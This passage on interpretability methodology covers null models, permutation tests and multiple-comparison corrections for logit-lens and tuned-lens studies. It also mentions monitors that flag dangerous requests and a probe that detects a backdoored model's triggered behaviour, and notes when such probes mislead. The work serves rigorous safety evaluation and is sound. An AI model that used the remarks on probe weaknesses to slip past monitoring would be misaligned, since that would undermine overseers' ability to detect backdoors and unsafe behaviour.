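In a lens study, the questions might be whether the model will refuse each of 500 prompts, and the explanation might be a rule based on negative words decoded at layer 20. A low error is evidence that the rule predicts refusals, but the same rule could have a high error if the questions also cover what the model does after an ablation. The researcher should report the uncertainty of the error estimate and compare the estimate with one from a *null model*, a version of the system that lacks the proposed mechanism but is otherwise as similar as possible.

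To run the comparison, the researcher computes the same score on $B$ null models and counts the number $r$ that do at least as well as the real one. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + r}{B + 1}.$$

The paper applied this test to probes on BERT, an older language model, with 100 randomly reinitialised copies as null models. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than random guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only at the middle layers. A layer that fails the test may still contain the information, because the words of a review carry much of its sentiment and some of it survives even random layers. Comparing a probe with random guessing therefore credits the model with information that was already in the input.

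### Null models for decoding

A lens study that contrasts harmful with harmless prompts could use several null models, and each rules out a different explanation.

| Null model | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| The same architecture with random weights | The input and architecture alone produce the contrast |
| Random layers between the original token vectors and unembedding | Associations between input and output words, such as "bomb" and "danger", produce it |
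| Shuffled "harmful" and "harmless" labels | The two groups of prompts differ by chance |
| Random words matched for frequency and length | Almost any list of words would show it |
| An untrained lens, such as a random rotation before decoding | Almost any set of directions would show it |

Comparing a trained model with one that has random weights requires a score that doesn't depend on how confident the readouts are. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) shows that, under common modern initialization schemes, an untrained model gives every token nearly the same probability, and the probabilities get closer to equal as the model gets wider. Almost any trained model would therefore show a larger difference in the probability of "danger" than an untrained one. AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on ranking.

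A pattern that is stronger with the real labels than with shuffled ones is unlikely to be due to chance, but this doesn't show that the model learned it. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) compares how different image models arrange the same set of words. In every comparison, the models agreed more than in any shuffled version, even when one of them was untrained. A detector that trains a classifier on readouts should also be tested by training the classifier on random labels. Barez and colleagues recommend this test for probes, since a flexible classifier may do well even on meaningless labels.

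*Silent Dissent* (2026) studies AI agents that give in to a majority. Its score is how often the name of interest ranks in the top 100 tokens minus how often a control name does, averaged over a range of layers fixed in advance. If the lens raises all names together, the subtraction removes that effect.

An untrained lens that applies a random rotation to the hidden states can serve as a null model. The rotation preserves all the distances between the states, so a probe would work as well as before, but it destroys any match between directions and words. If the logit for "secretly" still separates two groups of prompts after the rotation, the word's meaning has little to do with the separation. This could happen in practice. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that detected a backdoored model's triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. The researchers who built it argued that the two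 groups of states were so far apart that many directions would separate them.

A better null for the tuned lens is a map trained on hidden states paired with the outputs of unrelated prompts. This map can learn which words are common but nothing about how a hidden state relates to its output, so any word it still shows comes from the lens. Resetting the map to its starting point isn't a suitable null, because that gives the logit lens.

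These tests can take little compute. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, rotations and shuffled labels require at most one pass through the model. But a study's result could pass all five tests and still reflect the style of the prompts rather than their harmfulness, as may have happened with Zhou and colleagues' classifiers, so the study also needs prompts with matched wording.

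### Searching 32 layers and 20 words

Suppose a study decodes all 32 layers of a chat model, tracks 20 words, and reports the word and layer with the largest contrast between harmful and harmless prompts. That is 32 × 20 = 640 comparisons. If harm had no effect on any readout, a 5% threshold would still give

$$640 \times 0.05 = 32$$

false positives on average. If the comparisons were independent, the largest contrast would typically be about 3.3 standard errors from zero. Reported alone, it would have a p-value of about 0.001.

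Neighbouring layers are correlated, however, because each layer only adds an update to the same residual stream. The average number of false positives remains 32, but they tend to occur at consecutive layers. In the extreme case, each word has the same contrast at every layer, so there are effectively only 20 tests. At least one word would then pass in $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$ of such studies, and it would pass at all 32 layers. Because a chance result can look this stable, persistence across layers is weak evidence that an effect is real.

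The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/640, or about 0.00008. This is stricter than necessary when the tests are correlated. A better method is to shuffle the labels of whole prompts, repeat the entire search, and record the largest of the 640 contrasts each time. Shuffling this way preserves the correlation between layers. If 40 of 999 shuffles give a maximum at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 41/1,000, or 0.041.

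The search must include every choice the researcher made after seeing results. The choice of word list can matter as much as the choice of layer. When Donnelly and colleagues scored the same Jacobian-lens readouts with a different set of words, the AUROC fell from 0.821 to 0.676 on real users' conversations and from 0.777 to 0.542 on reasoning problems.

Choosing the word and layer beforehand on separate prompts, as in the first step of the intervention protocol, makes a correction unnecessary. Neither separate prompts nor a correction will remove a contrast that comes from wording, because that contrast is not due to chance.

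### The case for exploratory readings

Barez and colleagues conclude in their November 2026 review that tokens decoded with the logit lens or the tuned lens represent at most information that can be recovered from the hidden state, not information that the model uses. By contrast, they describe the Jacobian lens as aiming to show what a model is computing. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) makes no such exception and calls lenses in general observational decoders.

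One can reply that a reading can be useful without causal proof. An auditor who sees "injection" among the decoded tokens for a puzzling transcript has a hypothesis to test, and a monitor that flags dangerous requests only needs to predict well. Joshi and colleagues discuss a broader argument from Nanda and others (2025), that researchers should judge interpretability by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. They answer that such success carries over to other settings only if the evidence rules out explanations that would work on the chosen task and fail elsewhere. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a practical benchmark without a null model can also produce false findings.

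The two sides largely agree about exploratory work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts hypothesis-generating work from its framework, and Joshi and colleagues don't want their checklist to discourage such work. Barez and colleagues recommend probes for suggesting hypotheses and deciding what to examine first, but not for judging whether a model is safe. The same division makes sense for lenses. A developer who cites a clean readout as a reason to release a model is using it as a test, so it has to meet the standard for a test even if the developer calls it exploratory.

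A follow-up test can make an explanation much more credible, even when most of the suggested explanations are wrong. Suppose that one of ten is right, as in the earlier example, and that the researcher tests each on new prompts with a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. On average, 0.8 true and 0.45 false explanations pass, so an explanation that passes has about a 64% chance of being true, up from 10%.

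Readers can apply the right standard only if a paper reports which analyses were chosen before the results were known. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) asks researchers to declare in advance which analyses test a hypothesis. It also asks them to disclose how many prompts they tried in pilot runs, since they may have kept one because it gave the expected pattern. In a lens study, researchers would also need to disclose the words, layers, positions and lenses they tried. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), which looks for intermediate values inside models, includes a table labeling each analysis as preregistered, exploratory, post hoc or pilot.

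*Before the Choice* (2026) fixed its predictors and thresholds before running its main test once on 293 pairs of examples. The test failed on three contrasts. Later analysis of other data suggested a more precise hypothesis about the difference between chosen and unchosen options. The paper reports the original test as failed and the new pattern as a hypothesis that needs a fresh test set, which nobody has collected yet.
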